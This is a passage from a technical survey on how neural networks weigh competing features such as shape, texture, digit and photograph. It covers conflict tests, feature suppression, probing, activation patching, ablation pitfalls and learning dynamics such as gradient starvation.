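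| ResNet-50, strongest adversarial training | 73.8% | 0.43 | 0.50 |

The standard ResNet-50 is almost equally sensitive to shape and texture, although it usually follows texture on conflict images. The adversarially trained network appears to be the most shape-biased of the five, but it is worse than the standard network at recognising either shapes or textures. Its shape bias alone would give the false impression that it had become better at using shape.

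The BagNet is a useful check on the new benchmark because its architecture prevents it from detecting outlines. As expected, its shape sensitivity is close to zero. Convolutional networks that combine information over larger areas of the image tended to be more sensitive to shape and less sensitive to texture.

Kim and colleagues rely more on a different check. They compared ResNet-50s trained in various ways and asked whether each benchmark showed the change they expected. On REFINED-BIAS, training methods that should encourage the use of shape shifted the preference towards shape, and adversarial training made no significant difference. On the conflict images, adversarial training produced a large shift, while two of the shape-encouraging methods had no significant effect. This is weaker evidence than the BagNet result, because it assumes that adversarial training doesn't change the balance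 between shape and texture, which is something a benchmark should test. The result also depends on the choice of categories. When they used categories without a particularly distinctive shape or texture, none of the shape-encouraging methods had a significant effect, but adversarial training did.

REFINED-BIAS also tests the two features without conflict. Each image contains only one of them, so the benchmark measures how well a network can use a feature when the other is missing. In the earlier example with two features A and B, the rule sign(2A + B) gets every label right from either feature alone. Its preference would be exactly 50%, but it follows A whenever the two disagree. ResNet-50's nearly equal sensitivities are therefore compatible with it following texture whenever the features conflict.

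### Taking information away

Burgert and colleagues also dropped the conflict between features, but they started from ordinary photographs and weakened one feature at a time. They divided the accuracy on the altered images by the accuracy on the originals. A low ratio means that the network needed what the alteration removed.

To suppress texture, they applied a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces while keeping strong edges. To suppress colour, they converted the images to greyscale. To suppress shape, they cut each image into square tiles and shuffled them. Shuffling a 3-by-3 grid, with tiles about 75 pixels wide, breaks up the object's overall outline (global shape) but leaves many of its parts intact. Shuffling a 6-by-6 grid, with tiles about 37 pixels wide, also breaks up the parts (local shape).

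The test used 50 photographs from each of 16 categories. Twenty people took part, and this time they chose from a list of category names instead of icons. The table gives the share of accuracy that people and networks kept.

| | Texture suppressed | Global shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Colour suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 97% | 76% | 100% |
| ResNet50, standard training | 80% | 83% | 28% | 92% |
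| ResNet50, modern training | 87% | 94% | 62% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 93% | 95% | 65% | 97% |
| CLIP | 95% | 96% | 76% | 98% |

ConvNeXtV2 is a more recent convolutional network, and CLIP learned to match images with their captions. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape, not texture, and that modern training reduces this dependence. The standard network depended more on local shape than on texture in 88% of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Local shape mattered unusually little for some classes, including zebras, spider's webs and stone walls.

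The researchers also suppressed two features at once. Networks kept the most accuracy when only shape remained, less when only texture remained, and very little when only colour remained. But the ranking depended on the kind of image. Networks trained on aerial and satellite images lost a lot of accuracy when texture was weak, and those trained on medical images tended to depend more on colour.

The case against texture bias depends almost entirely on the 6-by-6 grid. Smoothing the texture reduced the standard ResNet50's accuracy slightly more than breaking up the global outline did. This agrees with Geirhos and colleagues' view that such networks rely more on small-scale information than on the overall outline. The remaining dispute is partly about whether to call that information texture or local shape. A cat's eye or the neck of a bottle could survive both style transfer and a 3-by-3 shuffle,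 but a 6-by-6 shuffle could cut it in two. *Does resistance to style-transfer equal Global Shape Bias?* (2023) raises a related question, since a network could resist a change of texture by using local contours without combining them into a whole object.

Shuffling tiles also adds a grid of artificial edges to the image. Burgert and colleagues tested the effect of these edges by copying only the tile borders onto unshuffled photographs. With an 8-by-8 grid, the standard ResNet50 scored 0.540 on these images and 0.069 on shuffled ones, so the borders alone account for about half of the total loss. The borders also interrupt some real contours, so not all of this loss is an artefact, but the total loss under shuffling clearly overstates how much the network needs the arrangement of the parts. ConvNeXtV2 scored 0.911 with the borders and 0.347 with shuffling, so the borders explain much less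 of its loss.

### Matching the damage

A drop in accuracy depends on how much the network needs a feature and on how much of that feature the researcher removed. If one alteration is much stronger than the other, a researcher learns little about the network by comparing the two drops. Burgert and colleagues' measurements suggest this could be a problem. On their scales, where the original image scores 1, smoothing left a texture score of 0.52, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left a shape score of 0.18.

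Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* that these two scales aren't directly comparable. In their example, moving a photograph of a cat five pixels to the side greatly lowers the shape score, which compares edges at the same positions, but the cat is still obviously a cat. They therefore propose measuring how much information about the category an alteration destroys, whichever feature it targets.

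Their Semantic Degradation Index (SDI) starts by describing each image with a list of numbers that record the strength of patterns at various scales and positions. These numbers come from a fixed formula, not a trained network. Standard statistical methods then find the combinations of numbers that best separate the 16 categories in the original photographs. These combinations place each image at a point z_i in a space of at most 15 dimensions. Altered images go into the same space without refitting it.

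If the categories are easy to tell apart, their centres are far from each other and the images in each category lie close together. Let μ_k be the centre of category k, n_k its number of images and μ the centre of all the images. The spread between categories and the spread within them are

S_B = Σ_k n_k · ‖μ_k − μ‖²

S_W = Σ_k Σ_(i in k) ‖z_i − μ_k‖².

The separability J is S_B / (S_W + ε), where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The index compares separability after an alteration with separability in the originals:

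SDI = 1 − J_altered / J_original.

An alteration that leaves the categories as separable as before has an SDI of 0. If J falls from 4 to 1, the SDI is 0.75.

Jiang and colleagues suppressed texture with Gaussian blur and shape with grid distortion, which stretches parts of the image in different directions. They applied both at many strengths and compared the networks' remaining accuracy at similar SDI values. All five convolutional networks (ResNet50, ConvNeXt, EfficientNet, InceptionV3 and MobileNetV4) lost more accuracy under blur than under distortion. This suggests that they depend more on texture than on shape, the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues concluded.

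The result may have reversed for some reason other than matching the damage. Jiang and colleagues also report accuracies at one fixed setting of each alteration, without matching. On average, the five networks kept 68.3% of their accuracy under blur and 72.3% under distortion, which already pointed towards texture. Only EfficientNet leaned the other way, keeping 75.5% under blur and 72.7% under distortion. The change of methods could explain much of the reversal because grid distortion, unlike tile shuffling, doesn't cut objects into pieces or add tile borders. To separate the two explanations, researchers could put shuffled tiles on the same SDI scale and see whether they still cause the larger loss.

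The method of suppressing texture changed too. Gaussian blur softens all edges, including the contours that define shape. Burgert and colleagues measured a shape score of 0.66 after Gaussian blur and 0.80 after bilateral filtering. In earlier work by Geirhos and colleagues, a network trained on repainted images had a strong shape bias, but blur was the one distortion it handled worse than the standard network did. They suggest that it may have come to rely on sharp edges. A network that uses shape can therefore lose accuracy under blur.

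The index is itself vulnerable to overfitting, because Jiang and colleagues fit the space to the same 800 photographs that they use to measure the original separability, starting from up to 512 dimensions. With so many dimensions and so few images, the fit can partly reflect accidental differences between the categories. An alteration might then lower J by disrupting those differences, even if it removed little that would help anyone recognise the object. Fitting the space on separate photographs would avoid this. Jiang and colleagues found broadly similar trends with several other measures of separability, but they acknowledge that their conclusions depend on the image descriptions, alterations and networks they chose.

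Human accuracy is another rough baseline. People kept 98% of their accuracy with texture suppressed and 76% after the 6-by-6 shuffle, which suggests that the shuffle did remove more of what identifies the object. But the standard ResNet50 kept only 28% after the shuffle. Dividing its results by the human ones gives 0.81 for texture and 0.36 for local shape, so even relative to people, the network was much more sensitive to the shuffle than to the smoothing. This comparison isn't neutral either, since people may depend more on shape than on texture.

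### Winning a conflict and being needed

Jiang and colleagues distinguish between preference, which is the feature a network follows when two disagree, and reliance, which is how much ordinary recognition depends on a feature. This report uses "reliance" more broadly, so "being needed" is a clearer name for their second term. Conflict images test preference, while suppressing a feature tests how much it is needed. A network can follow texture in every conflict image and still need shape far more than texture for ordinary recognition.

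Suppose texture is distinctive enough to identify the object in 30% of photographs, and a network always follows it in those. In the other 70% the network uses shape, which is right 90% of the time whether or not the texture is distinctive. Its accuracy on unaltered photographs is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 93%. If a researcher removes texture, the network uses shape throughout and gets 90% right, or 97% of its original accuracy. If the researcher removes shape instead, the network gets the photographs with distinctive textures right and guesses among 16 categories on the rest, so its accuracy is about 34%, or 37% of the original. On conflict images made from distinctive textures, the network always follows texture, so its shape bias is zero.

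Something similar may be true of real networks. Geirhos and colleagues deliberately chose texture pictures that all their networks could classify, but the texture in an ordinary photograph of a bottle or a car may reveal much less about the object. Their result and that of Burgert and colleagues could therefore both be right about the same ResNet-50. A network that doesn't follow shape when it conflicts with texture may also still have information about shape in its activations.

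Conversely, a network that computes sign(2A + B) follows A whenever the two features conflict, but it can still classify correctly from B when A is suppressed. Suppression tests can therefore underestimate the influence of a feature that has a good substitute, just as randomising single features can in synthetic data.

Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026), in *The Shape of Events*, used both kinds of test on the same networks. One network had learned partly by imitating a model trained on recordings from an event camera, a sensor that registers only changes in brightness. Its shape bias on conflict images was 38%, compared with 21% for the standard network, and its accuracy fell more steeply as the shuffled tiles got smaller. The two tests agree here, but Kihara and colleagues treat them as complementary because a preference for shape in conflicts doesn't by itself show that a network needs shape.

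Shape bias was a poor predictor of how well networks could use shape alone. Kihara and colleagues list both scores for seven networks. The adversarially trained one had the highest shape bias (57%) but the lowest accuracy on a collection of sketches (21.3%, compared with 23.7% for the standard network). As in Kim and colleagues' results, a network can follow shape more often when cues conflict without being any better at recognising shapes.

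The conflict test is still the relevant test of the priority order, because the order is defined by what happens when features disagree. Its results depend on the quality of its images, and they apply only to the strengths at which those images present each feature. A better test would vary the strength of shape and texture separately, check that people and networks can recognise each one alone, and record every answer, including those that match neither. The loss of accuracy on blurred photographs is more useful than shape bias for predicting whether a network will still work with a camera that is slightly out of focus.

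## Reading and changing features inside the network

A network that classifies every conflict image by texture may still compute the object's shape. Researchers can't tell this from its answers, so they also use probes to read features from its activations, or change the activations to see whether the output changes.

### Reading a feature from frozen activations

To train a linear probe, or decoder, a researcher freezes the network's weights, runs labelled images through it and records the activations of one layer. The decoder computes a weighted sum of these activations for each possible value of the feature and picks the value with the largest sum. Its accuracy on new images is the feature's decodability at that layer.

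Hermann and Lampinen decoded shape, texture and colour from AlexNet and ResNet-50 networks, using decoders trained on images in which the three features varied independently. If every triangle had been red, for example, a decoder could have scored perfectly on shape by detecting only colour.

Much of this information is present before training, because random weights scramble an image without erasing it. The decoders identified colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet. In another set of images, where a large letter was made of many small copies of a different letter, they identified each letter from the same layer more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% for guessing.

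Training networks to classify by one feature while the others varied independently made that feature easier to decode. The other features became harder to decode than in the untrained network, though decoding accuracy stayed above chance.

In networks trained on data where two features both always predicted the label, one feature became far more decodable than the other. When colour was paired with shape, colour was more decodable, and when shape was paired with texture, shape was. In some layers of AlexNet, the less decodable feature was even harder to decode than in the untrained network, so training had partly removed information that predicted the label perfectly.

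Untrained networks show the same ranking, so decoding features from an untrained network could be a way to forecast, with little compute, which feature it will favour after training. The evidence is limited to three features, and colour never competed directly with texture.

Partial redundancy made surprisingly little difference. When one feature always gave the label and a second matched it only some of the time, the second stayed at about the same reduced level for most degrees of correlation. It rose slightly above its untrained level only when the two features matched in 90% of images.

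### An easy feature at 0.8 against a hard one at 0.9

Hermann and Lampinen also tested whether networks relied on an easy feature or a hard one, including when the hard one predicted the label better. Each input was a string of 32 bits. A single linear layer could read the easy feature from the first 16 bits, while the hard feature was the parity of two of the last 16. The hard feature always had a predictive power of 0.9, and the researchers varied the easy feature's predictive power from 0.5 to 1. They trained five-layer networks on 256 examples, then measured how much the networks relied on each feature using test data in which the other feature carried no information.

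The networks relied on the hard feature when the easy one was a poor guide. But they had already switched to the easy feature by the time its predictive power reached 0.8. The two features made their errors independently, so when they disagreed, the hard one was right in

(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 69%

of cases. The best strategy was therefore to follow the hard feature every time, which gives 90% accuracy. Following the easy one gives 80%. Scarce data may explain part of this preference, since 256 examples are few for learning a parity hidden among irrelevant bits.

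Decoders could recover the easy feature fairly well even when it was useless for the task, but they could recover the hard feature reliably only when the network used it. A nonlinear decoder with eight times as much data recovered little more of the hard feature. Yet decoders could read individual input bits with about 80% accuracy, even from the half of the string that the network had no reason to use. The networks had kept many of the raw bits but had not computed their parity.

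If a strong decoder can't find a complex feature at some layer, the network probably isn't using it there. Finding the feature is much weaker evidence that the network does use it. The strength of the feature's signal is also a poor guide. *Representation biases* describes a network that computed an easy feature and a hard one equally well, although the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard one for only about 5%.

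### Erasing a feature before the output is read

A more direct test of use is to erase the feature from the activations and see whether performance suffers. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. They trained a linear probe to read a property, such as whether a word begins a phrase, from BERT's final activations. They then deleted the directions that the probe used. For one direction w of length 1, the activations h become

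h′ = h − (w · h)w,

which leaves nothing along w. A new probe may still find the property along other directions, so they repeated the two steps until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common value. Finally, they passed the cleaned activations to BERT's output layer.

Deleting directions can do damage whatever they represent, so the researchers also deleted the same number of random directions as a control. The table shows results for words that were visible in BERT's input. Before any deletion, BERT predicted these words with about 94% accuracy.

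| Property | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy, property erased | Word accuracy, random directions erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

Probes could read phrase boundaries quite well, but BERT's output layer did not depend on them. Erasing the property that probes read least accurately did the most damage. This is weak evidence that BERT uses that property, because the procedure deleted 738 of the 768 dimensions, and deleting random dimensions instead was almost as harmful.

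The phrase result is also limited because, as Elazar and colleagues suggest, BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers, where this test would not detect it. When BERT had to predict hidden words, erasing information about where phrases start lowered its accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, and erasing information about where they end lowered it to 56.2%. Random deletions lowered accuracy slightly less, so the boundaries may have had a small effect on this task.

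Erasure can also remove too much, because it takes away anything that shares directions with the target property, or too little, because it leaves information that only a nonlinear classifier could read. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) replaces the repeated deletions with two methods that should remove the property more precisely. The choice of task also matters. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) erases information about whether a noun is singular or plural and then tests verb agreement, which requires that information. If the model still performs well, it must have another source for the information.

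### Copying a feature from one run into another

Erasing a feature shows whether the output depends on it. To test whether a feature can control the output, researchers copy it from one input to another, which is called an interchange intervention or activation patching. *Understanding AI from the Inside* makes the same distinction.

In the network trained on zeros with cars and ones with trucks, the researcher first runs an image of a zero and a car and saves the activations that represent the digit at one layer. The researcher then runs an image of a one and a truck, replacing its digit activations at that layer with the saved ones. The later layers now receive a zero with a truck. The researcher then repeats the experiment, copying the photograph's activations instead.

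| Copied from the zero-and-car run | Answer if the digit has priority | Answer if the photograph has priority |
|---|---|---|
| Digit | Car | Truck |
| Photograph | Truck | Car |

If both copies change the answer to "car", the copied activations probably contain information about both features. If neither does, the network may have made its decision before that layer, or the later layers may receive the original feature by another route.

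As in a conflict test, scores give more information than answers, because a copied feature may shift the score without changing the label.

Both images in this experiment are familiar pairings, so the conflict arises only inside the network. The later layers still receive a combination of activations that training never produced. The researcher also needs re-paired images to find the digit activations, because in the training images anything that tracks the digit also tracks the photograph.

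A copied feature can affect the output without controlling it. *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* (2026) reports 384 interchanges in a model that handles both images and text. None produced the answer the copied state implied, although some interventions had other effects. The 384 trials came from only 16 pairs of problems, so they are far from independent.

### Three ways to find the same answer

Language models provide an example of redundant features. Given "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea", a model can answer "What does Tim love?" in three ways, all of which give the same answer. It can retrieve the item in the fourth pair (the positional mechanism), retrieve the item joined to Tim (the lexical mechanism), or follow a pointer directly to "tea" (the reflexive mechanism).

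Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, separated the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms with the companion text "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea", followed by "What does Ann love?" They copied the activations at the last word of this text into the run on the original text. The positional mechanism then selects the second pair in the original text and gives "jam". The lexical mechanism selects the item paired with Ann in the original text and gives "ale", while the reflexive mechanism points to "pie". If the copy has no effect, the answer is still "tea".

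A copy that makes the model answer "pie" might have transferred the answer itself rather than a pointer to it. To test this, the researchers changed the companion text so that Ann loved cod, a word absent from the original text. Copying at the usual layer did not make the model answer "cod". This is the expected result if the copy transferred a pointer, because the original text contained nothing for it to point to. Copying one layer later did produce "cod", because by then the model had retrieved the answer.

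With 20 pairs or groups in the text, position controlled the answer near the beginning and end of the list but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms had more influence there. This pattern held across nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The priority order therefore depended on the input, and a single average over the whole list would have hidden this.

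Gur-Arieh and colleagues modelled the score of the item in group i as a sum:

Y_i = w_pos · N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex · 1[i = i_L] + w_ref · 1[i = i_R].

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms select. N is a bell curve centred on i_P, with a width σ that depends on the position. Each 1[…] equals 1 for the selected group and 0 for the others. The weights w_lex and w_ref also vary with the selected group. The model's predictions scored about 0.95 on a scale where 1 means identical probabilities. Position alone scored 0.44, worse than giving every item the same probability.

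This is weaker evidence than it seems for adding features up instead of checking them in order, because the researchers fitted the formula to probabilities averaged over 150 interventions for each combination of positions. A model that used one mechanism on some texts and another on others could have similar averages, just as a random choice between features can resemble an equal mixture.

The balance between these mechanisms also depends on the architecture. Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, repeated the test on 22 models. The positional mechanism had the largest share in all 13 models that encode word positions in the same standard way (RoPE) in every layer. In the other nine, which vary the encoding between layers, the lexical or the reflexive mechanism had the largest share.

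To isolate the cause, they compared models of 665 million parameters that differed only in these design choices. In the standard model, the ratio of positional answers to lexical and reflexive ones was 0.30. Restricting half of the layers to nearby words did not lower the ratio, which was 0.40. When they also removed the position encoding from the other half, which attend to the whole text, the ratio fell to 0.14. The lexical mechanism already had the largest share in the standard model on this task, so the experiment shows that position encoding changes the relative influence of the mechanisms, but not that it can reverse their order.

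### Zero is not always neutral

Researchers often switch off, or ablate, part of a network by setting its activations to zero. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) shows how this can mislead. A small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, answered questions about capitals by choosing between two cities. Ablating 12 selected neurons reduced its preference for the right answer by 27%, while ablating 12 random ones had almost no effect. This seems to show that the 12 selected neurons held information about the answer.

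But replacing the neurons' values with their values from other capital questions had almost no effect. Their activations were nearly the same whatever the question, so they could hardly have determined which city the model gave. Zeroing them had removed a constant that later layers needed. As with randomising in the input, using values from another example is a better test than zeroing of whether a component carries the feature.

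The same problem affects *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* (Hu, 2025), which tested models that take both images and text on a version of the Stroop task. In the Stroop task, a person has to name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. Hu gave 13 models images containing two colour words and asked for both ink colours. The first word matched its ink in some images but not in others.

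In one of these models, InternVL 3.5 4B, Hu found a group of features in layers 24 and 25 that were more active on a mismatched second word when the first word had also been mismatched. Hu set these features to zero and counted errors on the second word.

| First word | Second word | Errors before | Errors after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches its ink | Mismatched | 17.5% | 59.2% |
| Mismatched | Mismatched | 2.5% | 20.8% |

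Ablating the features had little effect when the second word matched its ink. This suggests that the features help the model follow the instructions when word and colour conflict. But when they match, the model can also get the right answer by reading the word, so this comparison could miss a general loss of the ability to name colours.

The ablated model sometimes answered "ink" instead of any colour, so some errors were clearly not cases of the written word overriding the colour. The features were also active in many unrelated contexts, which makes it more plausible that ablating them damaged the model generally. A clearer test of whether they affect the priority order would be to replace their values with those from other images and count how often the model then gives the written word.

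### Components that cover for each other

A component may have contributed to a network's output even if ablating it changes nothing. *Representation in large language models* (2025) compares this to an event with two sufficient causes, which would have happened even without one of them. For example, the rule sign(2A + B) still gives the right label on matched inputs when A is removed, because B is enough to produce it.

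*The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which encourages redundancy by switching off random units during training.

Researchers measure this by comparing a component's direct contribution to a logit with how much the logit falls when they replace the component's output. If an attention head contributes 2.0 but the logit falls by only 0.5, later components have made up the other 1.5. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured this for individual heads on a million tokens (words or parts of words). Many heads in the later layers showed some repair, but a small change in the logits usually remained.

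In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". They identified three connections between components and cut them in every combination. Cutting any one left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but cutting any two lowered it to about 31%, well below the 50% expected from guessing between the two names. Cutting the connections only one at a time would have suggested that none of them mattered.

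A similar problem arises when a network spreads one feature over many units. In a language model described in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026), some units distinguished words like "the" and "of" from words with more content. Ablating one of these units barely changed the predictions. The paper recommends removing the feature's direction from the whole layer, which takes the information from all the units at once.

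Erasing the digit from matched images is therefore a poor test of the priority order, since the network can use the photograph instead. On re-paired images, the photograph points to the other label, so it can't hide the effect of erasing the digit.

### Features that share directions

Erasing or copying one feature may change another if the network stores them along overlapping directions. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) describes this as a common problem in language models and tries to reduce it by making features closer to perpendicular.

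Suppose the digit and the photograph each have a direction of length 1, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.6. Moving the activations by 2 units along the digit direction then also moves them by 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 units along the photograph direction. If the answer changes, the shift along the photograph direction may be part of the cause. Erasing the digit direction also affects the photograph direction, shortening it to √(1 − 0.6²) = 0.8 of its length.

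After changing the digit, the researcher can test whether a probe still classifies the photograph as accurately as before. If accuracy drops, the intervention has affected both. This check only covers features that researchers have labeled, and a linear probe may miss changes in how the network encodes the photograph nonlinearly.

The overlap is a bigger problem when both features always predicted the label in training. A network that combines them early may have a direction for "car class" and no separate directions for the zero and the car. Copying that direction would change the answer but would not show which feature had priority.

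### Several mechanisms that fit the same behaviour

Even a successful intervention may fit more than one account of how the network decides. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied a network small enough to check exhaustively. It had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 parts of the network that each computed XOR perfectly on their own, and on average more than 500 ways to interpret each part as a series of logical steps.

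They also started from two different algorithms for XOR and searched for units that could represent their intermediate steps. They found 159 ways to match an algorithm to the network so that every interchange had the predicted effect, including at least one for each algorithm. Larger networks had more matching explanations, while networks trained on several tasks at once had fewer.

Similar ambiguities occur in trained language models. Yavuz asked models who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King* (Scar). Yavuz then replaced the activations of 12 neurons with those recorded when the question was who the main character is, and the preferred answer changed to "Simba". Among all questions of this kind where the copying worked, two groups of neurons with no members in common could each produce the change in 3 of 10 cases for one model, 7 of 10 for another and 7 of 8 for a third.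 This was more common when the model's confidence in its original answer was lower.

In GPT-2, Chen and colleagues found two sets of more than 1,100 connections that each gave perfect accuracy on the sentence task when everything else was off. The two sets shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of the total. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model contains several mechanisms for the task, all active in normal use. But when they removed one set and kept the rest of the model, including most of the other set, accuracy fell to about 46%. Evidently, a set of connections that works alone can't always take over inside the full network.

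The choice of method can make the problem much worse. To test whether a network implements an algorithm, researchers often train an alignment map, a function that translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if this map can be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves the task. The proof assumes, among other things, that each layer preserves all the information in the input and can lead to every possible output.

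In practice, they matched an algorithm for GPT-2's sentence task to language models with random weights, which can't do the task. With a complex map, every interchange had the predicted effect. Linear maps came close only in the fully trained model. Restricting the map to linear functions therefore makes the test more informative, but it relies on the assumption that networks store features linearly. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that researchers can learn the perfect map from limited data, so they should at least test it on new inputs.

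When digits and photographs are matched, the algorithms "follow the digit" and "follow the photograph" both give the same answers as the network, so a sufficiently flexible map could support either. Re-paired images rule out whichever algorithm gives answers that differ from the network's. They can show which feature takes priority even if many mechanisms could produce that order, because the order concerns only which feature the output follows.

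It is harder to show that a network checks the digit first and the photograph afterwards. One approach is to copy each feature at successive layers and find where copying it stops affecting the answer. If this happened several layers earlier for the digit than for the photograph, that would be evidence for a sequential process, provided that later layers had no other source of information about the digit.

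## The order in which features are learned

It is hard to show that a trained network processes the digit before the photograph, but fairly easy to see which it learns first. If the feature learned first always had priority afterwards, researchers could use the training curves to find the priority order, without building conflict images or intervening inside the network.

### Measuring when a network learns a feature

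The direct method is to save copies of the network during training, called checkpoints, and test each one. Qiu and colleagues do this in two ways. One is to measure the correlation between a feature f and the network's predicted label, both written as −1 or +1:

E[f(x) · sign(h(x))],

where h is the network's score and the average runs over inputs on which the two features are independent. Half of these inputs are conflicts. Once the network gets all the others right, its correlation with a feature equals the share of conflicts in which it follows that feature. The measure is then a conflict test repeated throughout training.

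The other way is to retrain only the last layer of each checkpoint to output the feature, then compute the same correlation. This shows when the feature is decodable, which can be long before it affects the output, or even before training. So "learned first" can mean first to affect the output or first to be decodable, and only the output measure gives direct evidence about priority.

Both methods require labelled features. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, avoided this by comparing the network with simpler models. Let F be the network's predictions, L the predictions of a simpler model and Y the true labels. The mutual information I(F;Y) is the number of bits that F provides about Y, and I(F;Y|L) is the number it provides to someone who already knows L. The difference,

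μ = I(F;Y) − I(F;Y|L),

is the part of the network's success that the simpler model explains. Suppose there are two equally common classes and a linear model is right 80% of the time, which is worth 0.28 bits. An early network that copies the linear model with random errors, and is right 70% of the time, has 0.12 bits, and the linear model explains all of them. A later network that is always right has 1 bit, of which the linear model explains 0.28.

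Nakkiran and colleagues found that early in training, a linear model explained nearly all of the networks' success on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 photographs and artificial data. In one task, the network had to tell the first five CIFAR-10 classes from the last five. When it had become as accurate as the linear model, that model explained 80% of its performance, compared with 31% of the performance of a random classifier with the same accuracy. The researchers also compared an 18-layer network with shallower ones and found similar but less distinct phases. They concluded that gradient descent learns functions of increasing complexity and retains the simpler ones.

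The evidence is stronger for the early phase than for retention. If a network labels every image correctly, its predictions match the labels, so μ equals I(L;Y) whatever rule the network uses. As the network becomes more accurate, a steady μ becomes weaker evidence that the network still uses the simple rule.

### Early and late features in a ResNet50

Fel and colleagues studied individual features in a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet for 90 epochs (passes through the data). They extracted 10,000 features from the penultimate layer. Their complexity score for a feature z is

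K = 1 − (1/n) · Σ I(f_ℓ → z),

where the sum runs over n layers and I(f_ℓ → z) measures how well a linear probe can predict z from layer ℓ. If z has a variance of 1, this is R², the share of its variation that the probe predicts. A feature with an R² of 0.9 at every layer has a complexity of 0.1. One that probes can read only at the last of ten layers has a complexity of about 0.9. The simple features included sky, sea, lines and watermarks, while the most complex included whiskers and insect legs.

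To measure when the network learned each feature, the study applied the same formula to the penultimate layer at successive epochs instead of to successive layers. Complex features generally became readable later, with a correlation of nearly 0.5 between complexity and time. There were many exceptions, since complexity accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in time. Because the study took its features from the finished network, this measure can't detect features that the network learned early and later lost.

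Simple and complex features also take different routes through the network. Each block of a ResNet adds the result of a new computation g_ℓ to a copy of its input:

f_(ℓ+1)(x) = f_ℓ(x) + g_ℓ(f_ℓ(x)).

Fel and colleagues compared the 100 simplest features with the 100 most complex. After about the third block, the copied part already carried nearly all the information about the simple features. The complex features developed gradually, through both the copied part and the new computations.

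The order of the layers is easy to confuse with the order of learning. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) describes what happens from earlier to later layers, not over the course of training, when it reports that networks "first encode spurious features and subsequently forget core features". A spurious feature is a misleading one, and a core feature is the one that the network should use.

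Fel and colleagues measured a feature's importance by its average contribution to the logit, ignoring the sign. After one epoch, importance had no clear relation to complexity. By epoch 90, simple features were generally more important than complex ones. Importance after the first epoch would therefore have been a poor predictor of the final ranking, even though simple features tend to appear early.

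The most important 1% of features also became simpler during training, meaning that probes could read them from earlier layers. Fel and colleagues compare this to sedimentation and suggest that the network finds shorter computations for the features it uses most. However, they extracted a new set of features at each epoch, so simpler features may have replaced complex ones in the top 1%. They also point out that early layers may not yet encode features in a form that linear probes can read, which would at first make the features seem more complex than they are.

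A feature with a high average contribution can still lose when it conflicts with another. Importance scores also depend on how common a feature is, so a common feature scores higher than a rare one with the same weight. Each complex feature contributes little, but removing more and more of them noticeably lowered the network's accuracy.

### Gradient starvation

The order in which features are learned can affect which one takes priority. Once a simple feature fits the training examples, the loss is nearly flat, so little gradient remains to strengthen other features.

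Suppose features A and B both equal the label on every example, but A has a signal strength of 1 and B only 0.1. The network is a weighted sum with weights w_A and w_B that start at zero. Its score times the label, called the margin, is

m = w_A + 0.1 · w_B.

The usual loss for classification, cross-entropy, is log(1 + e^(−m)) for two classes. Its slope has a size of 1/(1 + e^m), which is 0.5 at the start and only 0.01 once the margin reaches 4.6. Each weight grows in proportion to its feature's strength times this slope:

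dw_A/dt = 1/(1 + e^m)

dw_B/dt = 0.1/(1 + e^m).

Here t is the number of training steps times the step size. The table shows how much each feature adds to the margin, and how much B would add if A were missing from the data.

| Time | A's contribution | B's contribution | B's contribution without A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.53 | 0.05 | 0.44 |
| 10,000 | 9.13 | 0.09 | 4.57 |

At time 10,000, a network using B alone would have classified the examples with about 99% confidence. With A present, B's contribution is 50 times smaller, and the network follows A whenever the two conflict. B's growth becomes extremely slow but never stops.

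B is weak rather than complex in this example. A complex feature may also start slowly, because several weights have to grow before it affects the output. If a simple feature fits the examples in the meantime, the complex one loses most of its gradient before those weights have grown enough.

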